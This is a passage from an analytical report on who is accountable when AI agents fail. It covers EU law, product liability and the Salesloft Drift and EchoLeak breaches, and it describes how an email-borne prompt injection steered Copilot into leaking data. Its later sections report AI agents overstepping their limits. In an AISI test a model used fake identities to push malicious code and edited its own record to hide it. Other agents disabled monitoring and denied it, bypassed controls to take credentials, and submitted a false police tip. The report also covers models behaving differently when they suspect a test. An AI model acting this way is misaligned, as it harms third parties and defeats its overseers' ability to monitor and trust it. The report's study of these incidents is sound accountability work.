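| Tell applicants that a high-risk system helps decide | Deployer | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
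| Agree written terms | System provider and suppliers | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

If the retailer has become the provider, it will also have the system provider's duties.

Some of the postponed duties may never apply to this agent. A high-risk system already in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption gives companies a reason to put systems into use early, which is the opposite of what the Five Eyes agencies advise.

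An agent may not keep the exemption for long, because vendors often replace models. The model does the ranking, so replacing it would arguably be a significant change in design. If the vendor didn't announce the change, the retailer could lose its exemption without knowing. The retailer should at least ask the vendor for notice before any model change.

A failure could also involve two regulators. If the vendor built both the model and the agent and is the agent's provider, the AI Office supervises the vendor and a national authority supervises the retailer.

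### The Cyber Resilience Act and the makers of software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most software and devices that connect to a network, whether or not they use AI. It could therefore apply to parts of the retailer's support agent that the AI Act barely covers. The Cyber Resilience Act puts most duties on manufacturers, who are usually the only ones able to fix a product.

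From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to ship products with secure default settings, protect them from unauthorised access, and check third-party components. Manufacturers must also fix vulnerabilities for a support period, normally at least five years. Under the AI Act as amended, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity rule.

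The reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. It must also inform affected users, who could include the retailer.

If the retailer installs the connector on its own machines, the connector is a product under the Act and its maker has these duties. The Act covers a remote service only when it is part of a product, as when an app for a smart lock relies on the manufacturer's server. So a connector that runs entirely on the connector company's machines is probably outside the Act, although other EU rules cover some cloud providers.

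Prompt injection is also a problem under this law, which requires products to come without known exploitable vulnerabilities, subject to the maker's risk assessment. Every language model is known to be vulnerable to prompt injection. It makes more sense to read the law as requiring the maker to limit what an injected instruction can do, for example by capping the number of records an agent may open, because a strict reading could keep every agent off the market.

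### Who pays an injured person

Fines go to governments, while the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether customers download it or use it online. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume some of the facts the injured person has to prove when the technology makes them excessively hard to prove.

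Suppose a family buys an agent that tidies up home computers. It misunderstands a request and deletes twelve years of photographs, and a specialist charges €3,000 to recover them. A court finds defects in both the agent and another company's storage component, which the agent's maker had built into it. The two companies are jointly liable, so the family can demand the full €3,000 from either one. If the agent's maker pays, it can try to recover a share from the component's maker. If the component's maker has gone bankrupt, the agent's maker bears that loss, not the family.

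The maker of the final product can agree in a contract not to seek repayment from a small company that supplied a software component, but this does not affect the family's claim. A manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because a hacker contributed to the damage.

Joint liability determines who pays for the harm, but it does not settle which company must stop the agent when it starts deleting photographs. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party for each component would settle that, although it does not give the family a legal claim against the company named. The two approaches can work together, and companies that might have to pay for each other's mistakes have a good reason to agree in advance who will act.

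The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves. A driver whom the hiring agent wrongly rejected would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and the two hundred customers whose records leaked would need data protection law. Data protection law also lets a person claim the full amount from any one of several organisations responsible for the same damage. The retailer could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it.

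### Blaming the AI

In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets, flew and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused.

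In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled against Air Canada, which had argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected it. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

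The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave wrong information, whereas an agent can take actions. But if the retailer's support agent promised a customer a refund, it is hard to see why the retailer would have a better excuse than Air Canada. The ruling does not help divide responsibility between a deployer and its suppliers, because the case concerned only the airline and its customer, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

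California rules out a similar excuse by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The rule does not make anyone liable merely because an AI was involved. Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or present evidence that someone else was at fault. If the retailer's customers sued in California, none of the four companies could use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but each could still argue that the other three were at fault.

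### What Microsoft proposes for agents

On 8 December 2026, Microsoft published a proposal for US law and international cooperation. *AI safety can't wait* (Smith, 2026) introduces the proposal and warns that AI must remain under human control. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants mandatory safety tests for the most advanced models, according to *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (Reuters, 2026). *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the plan would let officials halt releases of such models by mid-2027.

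Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) makes more modest and mostly familiar proposals for agents. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would enforce those limits, monitor important actions and keep records that others can verify. Agents whose failures could have severe consequences would also need an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or shut them down.

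The case for placing the limits outside the model is fairly persuasive. *Microsoft's AI safety framework treats AI agents as insider risks* (Zorz, 2026) cites Canadian guidance that names a misconfigured sandbox as the main cause of seven of eight documented containment failures. Two of OpenAI's coding agents disabled alerts or removed a monitoring tool this year, and one denied it, so an agent should not be able to edit its own logs. Microsoft also includes its own Azure SRE Agent among the year's failures, because it bypassed controls to obtain credentials and stored them where it should not have.

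The accountable owner resembles the Cloud Security Alliance's Agent Owner and would depend on suppliers in the same way. Microsoft acknowledges that the companies behind an AI system see different risks and control different safeguards.

Microsoft also proposes a deadline for reporting critical incidents. Once another company has deployed a model, that company would generally have to make the report, with first notice to the government within 72 hours of confirming the incident. EU law already has several reporting rules, and they differ on who must report:

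| Rule | Who reports | Deadline for first notice |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection law, for leaks of personal data | The organisation that decides how the data is used | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| Cyber Resilience Act, for flaws under attack | The product's manufacturer | 24 hours after becoming aware |
| AI Act, for serious incidents that the deployer identifies in high-risk systems (postponed) | The deployer, first to the provider and then to the authorities | Immediately |
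| Microsoft's proposal, for critical incidents | Generally the company that deployed the model | 72 hours after confirming it |

The deployer often sees the harm first, so there is a sensible case for making it report. But it may need a supplier's logs to confirm what happened, and Microsoft's proposal counts the reporting deadline only from confirmation. A slow supplier could therefore delay the report for weeks without anyone missing the deadline. The proposal would be much stronger if it required suppliers to hand over evidence quickly.

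Many incidents would not count as critical. Zorz describes a threshold that covers stolen model weights, containment failures that affect national security, and safeguard failures that substantially cause significant harm to a third party. The leak of two hundred furniture customers' records might not qualify. Microsoft's proposal would at least spare companies some paperwork by letting them send a report to one place when they might otherwise have to file it with several regulators.

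Microsoft has a clear financial interest in its proposal. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* describes Copilot Cowork, an agent the company built for office tasks, and its *Responsible AI in 2026* promotes tools for testing agents and controlling them as they run. A law that required such controls could bring Microsoft customers, and making deployers report incidents would move some work from model suppliers to the businesses that use their models. But the plan would also require cloud companies, including Microsoft, to check who is buying access to powerful AI, and Microsoft's own models could face government tests.

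Some early coverage simply passed on Microsoft's warning. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes Smith's complaint that the industry has built a system that "no one within it controls or feels fully accountable to address". Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, instead accuses the company of double standards and of "pulling up the ladder" on smaller rivals.

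The mandatory tests are for the most advanced models, which few small companies build, so the complaint about smaller rivals seems stronger against the rules for agents. Every small company that makes an agent would need identities, outside controls and verifiable records, and Microsoft already sells or supplies tools for some of that work.

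## Two security failures of 2025: Salesloft Drift and EchoLeak

Security failures show who was able to carry out the duties that laws and frameworks assign. Two failures from 2025 are well documented. In August, an attacker used access tokens stolen from Salesloft, the supplier of a chat agent called Drift, to copy data from the systems of Salesloft's customers. In June, researchers revealed EchoLeak, a flaw that could let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, disclose private data.

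These cases can show who was able to prevent, notice and repair each failure, but not how common such failures are, because both became well known for reasons that have little to do with frequency. Several of Drift's affected customers were security companies, which tend to publish detailed accounts, and EchoLeak was found because researchers spent about three months looking for a flaw of this kind. Both cases also concern attacks, so they provide no evidence about the harm agents cause without an attacker.

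### How the attacker used Drift's tokens

Businesses put Drift on their websites to chat with visitors. Many also connected it to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records and support tickets. For each connection, Drift's owner, Salesloft, held an OAuth token that let Drift access Salesforce without a password.

According to notices in Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the attacker had access to the company's account on GitHub, a code-storage service, between March and June 2025. The attacker then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into GitHub. Salesloft mentioned GitHub access tokens in a later summary, but did not say how the attacker obtained them.

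Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who investigated the thefts for Google, judge in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attacker mainly wanted more credentials. People sometimes paste passwords or keys into support tickets, so tickets stolen from one company can give an attacker access to many other systems.

This timeline combines these accounts with Salesforce's *Security Advisories* and the report of Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company that used Drift:

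| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker explores Salesloft's GitHub account |
| 8–18 August | The attacker copies data from customers' Salesforce accounts |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens, and Salesloft posts a short notice |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare |
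| 26 August | Google publishes its investigators' report |
| 27–28 August | Salesforce disables its connections with Drift, then with all Salesloft products |
| 28 August | Google announces that it has revoked Drift's email tokens |
| 2 September | Cloudflare informs its own affected customers |
| 5 September | Salesloft takes Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft brings Drift back online |

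Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By early September, only 22 companies had confirmed they were affected, The Hacker News later reported. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since companies have good reasons not to disclose a breach and Cloudflare writes of hundreds of victims. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) overstates Google's finding by describing the more than 700 organisations as compromised rather than potentially affected.

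### Who noticed, and who told the customers

It is unclear who noticed the thefts first. Salesloft announced on 20 August that it had detected a security issue that day. But UpGuard, a security company, reports that Salesforce was first to identify the breach at Proofpoint, one of the affected customers. Salesforce was well placed to notice because it could see unusual activity from Drift's connections at many companies at once.

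Cloudflare learned of the breach from its suppliers. The attacker first got into Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how the account was organised. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's support tickets in just over three minutes, then deleted the record of the copying job. Cloudflare later reconstructed these events from the remaining logs, so it already had much of the evidence but no reason to look at it until the suppliers warned it.

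Salesloft's first notice described the revocation as a precaution and asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce. A customer could have followed these instructions without learning that anyone had taken its data. Cloudflare writes that it had no indication at the time that the revocation might concern its own systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App* notes that Salesloft added little until Google published its report six days later.

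The notice also assured customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the problem did not affect them. Google corrected this eight days later, on 28 August, after finding that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection. Until then, companies that had connected Drift only to their email had been wrongly told they were safe.

### Who could revoke access

Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke the Salesforce tokens for every customer at once. Google revoked the email tokens. Some customers had connected Drift to other products with API keys created inside those products, and Salesloft asked them to revoke the keys themselves, one product at a time. Workday, another Drift customer, disconnected the app and invalidated its tokens after learning of the problem on 23 August.

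None of this recovered the data. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for its own services, which it could replace because it had issued them. It found no sign that anyone had misused them. But customers might also have pasted in passwords for other companies' systems. Only the customers could change those, and Cloudflare warned them 16 days after the theft.

SpyCloud, a security company, had data exposed even though it was no longer a Drift customer, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift attacks hit Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler*. Most likely, its connection to Drift stayed active after its contract ended. ETSI's end-of-life provisions might not have prevented this, because they do not mention credentials.

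This is roughly what each party could do:

| Party | Prevent | Notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (Salesloft) | Protect its code and the tokens it stored | Spot the intruder in its GitHub and cloud accounts | Revoke OAuth tokens and take Drift offline |
| Platform (Salesforce) | Let customers restrict where a token works | Spot the same odd behaviour at many customers | Revoke tokens and disable the connection |
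| Customer | Restrict what Drift could read and from where | Check its Salesforce logs, once it knew to look | Revoke API keys, replace leaked credentials and warn its own customers |

The supplier had the most power to prevent the theft of the tokens, but customers had some power to make the stolen tokens useless.

### How one customer kept the attacker out

The attacker also had a token for the identity provider Okta. *The Salesloft incident* (Okta, 2025) explains that attempts to use it failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses. This defence depended on all three parties. Salesloft had declared which addresses Drift used, Salesforce let customers restrict access by address, and Okta had done the considerable work of setting up the restrictions. Okta would like to do the same with all its online software, but many suppliers do not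 offer the option.

The restriction might not have stopped a more careful attacker. This one had been inside Drift's cloud account, and requests sent from there could have come from an approved address. Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that received it, so that a copy does not work on another machine. Okta sells support for this feature, but the advice is reasonable.

Short-lived access tokens would have helped less than expected here, because the attacker also stole refresh tokens, which let the holder obtain a new access token when the old one expires.

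Cloudflare accepted that it was "responsible for the choice of tools we use" and apologised to its customers. Zscaler, a security company that also lost data, put more emphasis on its suppliers' role. CyberScoop quotes Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, as wanting to hear of any further findings from Salesloft and Salesforce "since this happened in their infrastructure".

Both companies have a point. Cloudflare could not have protected Salesloft's GitHub account, but it had some control over what Drift could reach. It had installed Drift so that website visitors could contact it, which probably doesn't require access to old support tickets. Cloudflare now advises companies to apply least privilege to outside applications and restrict them by IP address. Its apology is close to what the Cloud Security Alliance expects of an Agent Owner, who is accountable for an agent even when a supplier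 is at fault.

### How much of the Drift breach was about AI

Very little of the attack was specific to AI. The attacker stole credentials from a software supplier and used them directly, which works just as well when the supplier's product contains no AI. The investigators do not describe a prompt injection or any other manipulation of Drift's model.

From late October 2025, attackers also stole tokens from Gainsight, which makes software for managing customer relationships. Okta puts the number of affected organisations at more than 200. In June 2026, the same thing happened to Klue, a market research platform whose customers include the security companies Huntress and Tanium. *Klue Confirms Breach Exposed CRM Data Across Integrations* (Millward, 2026) reports that Klue's chief executive explained the breach publicly only after outside security companies had begun writing about it. Drift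 was therefore not an isolated case, although three breaches don't show how often suppliers lose tokens.

AI matters here mainly because agents need so many connections that one supplier can hold the credentials for many customers' data. An attacker who breaks into that supplier gets all those credentials at once.

The theft also bypassed every defence that works by watching the agent. Suppose a thief steals the furniture retailer's key from the connector company and uses it directly. The model's training, the $100 approval rule and all four layers of SafeHarness would not stop the thief, who never goes through the agent. A cap of five lookups per email would not help either if the platform company enforced it in the harness. The connector company would have to enforce a limit on the key itself.

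### EchoLeak: an email that Copilot obeyed

EchoLeak, by contrast, depended on AI. Goldman (2025) outlines the attack in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. An attacker sends an employee an innocent-looking email with hidden instructions. Copilot reads the employee's email in the background, so it can follow the instructions without the employee clicking on anything. It collects private data from the company's files and hides where the instructions came from.

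This is the same kind of indirect prompt injection as in the retailer's leak. Aim Labs, which found the flaw, explains in *EchoLeak* that an attacker could have obtained anything in the text Copilot was working from, including earlier chats and documents it had fetched.

Security specialists score the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft scores EchoLeak 9.3 (critical) and NIST scores it 7.5 (high). Both rate the attack as easy to carry out and the possible loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher because Microsoft also counts effects beyond the flawed component and a small risk that an attacker could alter data.

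No criminal is known to have used EchoLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited it, and the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation either. But Microsoft runs the service and has the best view of what Copilot did, so outsiders largely have to trust its answer.

### A repair only Microsoft could make

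Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could fix the flaw for everyone at once. Windows Central dates the fix to May 2025, the month before the flaw became public. If customers had installed the software themselves, each would have had to apply an update, and some would have been slow to do it.

Cloud companies often did not disclose flaws in the past if customers did not have to fix them. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) announced that the company would publish the critical ones anyway, so that it and its partners could learn from them. Microsoft tags these flaws to show that customers need to do nothing, and EchoLeak has that tag. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes another Copilot flaw that could disclose data, and the company had already dealt with that one too.

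Microsoft supplied both Copilot and the platform that held the data, so the table looks quite different from Drift's:

| Party | Prevent | Notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier (Microsoft, for Copilot) | Stop instructions in outside email from steering Copilot | Monitor Copilot and act on researchers' reports | Change Copilot on its own servers |
| Platform (Microsoft, for email and files) | Limit what Copilot can fetch and where data can go | Look for unusual access to files | Tighten those limits for every customer |
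| Customer | Keep outside email away from Copilot, or label sensitive files | Very little, because Copilot hid the source | Nothing, except restricting its own use of Copilot |

Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, even though one company was in charge of the repair. Aim reported it in January, and Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was very long for a problem like this. The repair was slow partly because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the new kind of flaw to them. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found further problems in May. CoSAI's rule of one accountable party is supposed to prevent companies from waiting for one another, but it does little about delays inside the accountable company.

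According to Aim Labs, customers could have reduced their risk during those months by setting Copilot to ignore outside email or by using labels that protect sensitive data, but Copilot's default settings very likely left most organisations exposed. Few would have changed the settings for a flaw they didn't know about, and ignoring outside email would have made Copilot less useful. Warning customers early would also have alerted attackers, so Aim was probably right to wait for the full fix before publishing, even though only Microsoft and Aim could judge the risk customers carried in the meantime.

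The fix also left the underlying weakness in place. Gruss attributes it to agents processing trusted and untrusted text together, and expects a lasting solution to require either a new design or mandatory guardrails around the model. Aim sells guardrails, but David C at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who has no product to sell, gives the same diagnosis.

Other providers can also reduce some of the damage centrally. In August 2025, Salesforce responded to prompt injection by making agents on its Agentforce platform ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as cancelling an order or resetting a password. The change applied automatically, but only to the standard actions that Salesforce supplies. If the furniture retailer had written its own refund action for an Agentforce agent, its staff would have had to switch on confirmation themselves.

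## The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, an AI agent attacked strangers during a test, although nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, was putting Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 through a hacking exercise when the model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. In the earlier cases, a thief stole Drift's tokens, and an EchoLeak attack would have required someone to write the malicious email. AISI disclosed the July incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report*, and on 23 October AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour.

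### The test and its limits

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for hacking exercises, with an existing one. Each agent had to solve a challenge on the network, such as finding a protected piece of data, and worked alone over many steps. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, including 43 runs with Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI made the test more permissive than ordinary use. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the cyber classifiers, the developers' filters against dangerous hacking, to measure the most a model can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time.

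Several limits did exist, and different parties had set them:

| Limit | Who set it | State during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Training against harmful behaviour | Anthropic | In place |
| Cyber classifiers | Anthropic | Switched off by AISI |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | AISI | In place, and no agent tried to break out |
| Internet restrictions | AISI | Open access |
| Instructions on what was in scope | AISI | Faulty in some runs, with no specific ban on deceiving people |
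| Monitoring | AISI | General security monitoring only |
| Review of proposed code | The open-source project | In place |

The project's own review stopped the malicious code, and the people who did that review did not know that a test was under way.

### What the model did and what harm followed

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). It then submitted a malicious change to a public code repository and used several fake identities to press the maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test, to approve it. When someone challenged the change in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

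One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI had meant the runs to be separate, but access to the open internet let one run affect later ones.

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort, so they were not 19 separate incidents.

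The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that some actions had limited effects outside the test. People outside AISI still had to deal with the attack. One member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment to check it. AISI admits that several cases only narrowly avoided harm and depended on human vigilance to do so.

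### Who answers to the maintainer?

Anthropic trained the model, and AISI configured and ran the test. The maintainer bore part of the risk without agreeing to it and had no contract with either organization. The furniture retailer's two hundred customers had at least chosen to deal with the shop and could complain to it. None of CoSAI's eight roles covers someone in the maintainer's position.

AISI was fairly frank about its own part, writing that its "evaluation design choices and specific configurations enabled the behaviour" to some degree. It had once judged the risk of open internet access acceptable, and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. AISI added that it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed explicit instructions to avoid such behaviour. This explanation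 also passes some of the responsibility back to the developers.

Anthropic's account of its own part changed. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's first statement, which called for "a broader conversation" about evaluating agents safely and assigned no fault. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed this incident and some of the company's own on a failure of operational security and two alignment issues: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. In October, the company called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

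Outsiders in the maintainer's position need prompt notice, an explanation, and help removing whatever the agent left behind. AISI did much of this within a week. Before publishing its report, AISI notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and tell the affected users. It also contacted other affected parties and arranged for METR, an independent evaluator, to review the incident.

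But the maintainer depended on AISI's willingness to do this. The Record notes that this and similar incidents raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. The US agencies' October guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties, but it is voluntary. Under Microsoft's proposed rule, reports would go to the government, not to the maintainer.

### Telling the model that the target was real

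Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated, so a natural explanation is that it mistakenly believed this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access.

On a long task, the harness periodically summarizes the agent's history so that it fits in the model's input. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real. They then let the model continue.

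Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with all 16 statements in place. But when the researchers asked it about the same situation directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the evidence, but this did not change what it did during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions.

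An explicit instruction worked much better. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Operators should therefore spell out prohibitions rather than expect an agent to infer them from the facts. But a failure rate of about one in eight is far too high for the instruction to be the only barrier. An instruction in the operator's own prompt might do better than one in a summary, but the experiment did not test that.

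Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One was that the repository contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the model finish its task. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and warn that it makes monitoring harder. In one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made it look acceptable.

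### Why the newer models' results are hard to read

The researchers also placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task:

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
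| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's got worse with each release. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better alignment training may have contributed to its models' improvement. But Anthropic's newer models also much more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

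This matters because models that suspect such a test generally don't attack. A model that holds back only when it suspects a test looks the same in the results as one that never attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use, where there might be nothing to suggest a test.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high, unlike the newer Anthropic models' figures, which could be too low. In 89% of Astra's runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, and a model that treats its environment as fake may attack more often than it would on the live internet. Astra's attacks were still outside its assigned task.

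The zero for GPT-5.5 is not very reassuring either. When it did not go through with an attack, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to get the access it needed, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. For Opus 5 and the models released after it, the stated reason was mostly harm or scope.

Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack in the 100 challenges, but they often continued one when the researchers replayed the original incident and placed them in the middle of Mythos 5's attack. Only Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the replay also counted preparations for an attack. Still, the newer models may be better at not starting an attack than at abandoning one. If so, an agent that takes over another agent's unfinished work needs its own check on what that work involves.

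### A false tip to the police

Anthropic found further problems in its own work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, reached data behind an access restriction or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

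In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that on 18 July the model filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was marked as spam, according to O'Mara (2026) in *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website*.

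CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Detecting and reporting it therefore took more than two months. Divided responsibility cannot explain the delay, because Anthropic had trained the model, set the task and run it. The police could see only the tip, so they had no obvious way to trace it to an AI company. Detectives might have spent those months on a false lead if they had taken it seriously.

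The task also made this kind of mistake fairly easy to foresee, because some random web pages contain forms that go to real people, and the model could submit them. A tool that filled in forms without sending them would have prevented the false tip whatever the model did.

### Does "misconfiguration" blame the operator too readily?

The Canadian guidance that Zorz cites lists a misconfigured sandbox as the main cause of seven of eight containment failures. Eight cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and choosing a "main" cause takes judgment when several things had to go wrong for a failure to happen.

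The word "misconfigured", in the ordinary sense of not set up as intended, fits four cases that Anthropic described in September. In those cases, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had connected it to the real internet. The word only partly fits the AISI incident. Faulty instructions in some runs did lead agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge within its scope. But AISI's larger mistake was misjudging the risk, since it opened internet access on purpose and some agents broke the limits even with correct instructions.

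If "misconfiguration" covered any setting that would have prevented the harm had someone chosen differently, almost every containment failure would qualify, because somebody could always have disconnected the machine. By the same reasoning, one could blame the model. In the 100 simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and Opus 5 in 1%, so replacing the model would also have prevented most of the attacks, at least in simulation.

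Investigators may also blame configuration first because an open network connection is easier to find than a flaw in a model's reasoning. Forkast reports that Anthropic initially described its own July incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, the company also named two alignment issues. An incident count based on early reports could therefore understate the developer's role.

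There is still a good argument for holding operators to a high standard. Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies", which attributes the attack to the evaluator rather than the model. AISI controlled the network and could have closed it without understanding why the model behaved as it did. Anthropic had also described both alignment issues in earlier system cards, so AISI had some warning, though this general warning was far from a prediction of fake identities. AISI (2026) now accepts that test environments must prevent harm regardless of how a model behaves.

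That is the right rule for designing a test, but it does not excuse the developer. In a separate analysis, AISI found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in cyber evaluations, and that more capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI concluded that training substantially shapes this behaviour, and operators do not control training.

AISI also had specialist staff, security monitoring and the ability to stop every run within an hour. Few deployers have all three. If AISI misjudged what its agent would do with an internet connection, a furniture shop is unlikely to judge better. The companies that supply the shop's agent should therefore ship it with external access turned off, and tell the shop what the model has done when given that access.

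## What agent makers disclose and what their contracts say

Before buying an agent, a shop can check what the maker publishes about the agent's safety and what it promises in the contract. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveys the information published about 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. The AI Agent Index (2025) website still carried that edition in June 2026, so the survey predates the newest agents.

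### How the Index chose and described its agents

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate agents, then screened them. To pass, an agent had to do most of a task by itself, make at least three tool calls without help, change things outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose and usable without engineering skills. The product or its maker had to be prominent, for example through a valuation of at least $1 billion.

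These rules favour large companies and exclude specialised agents, such as those that only write code. The final list has 12 chat assistants, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The furniture retailer would probably build its support agent on one of the business platforms.

Seven of the researchers used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each agent, and a second person checked each entry. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments.

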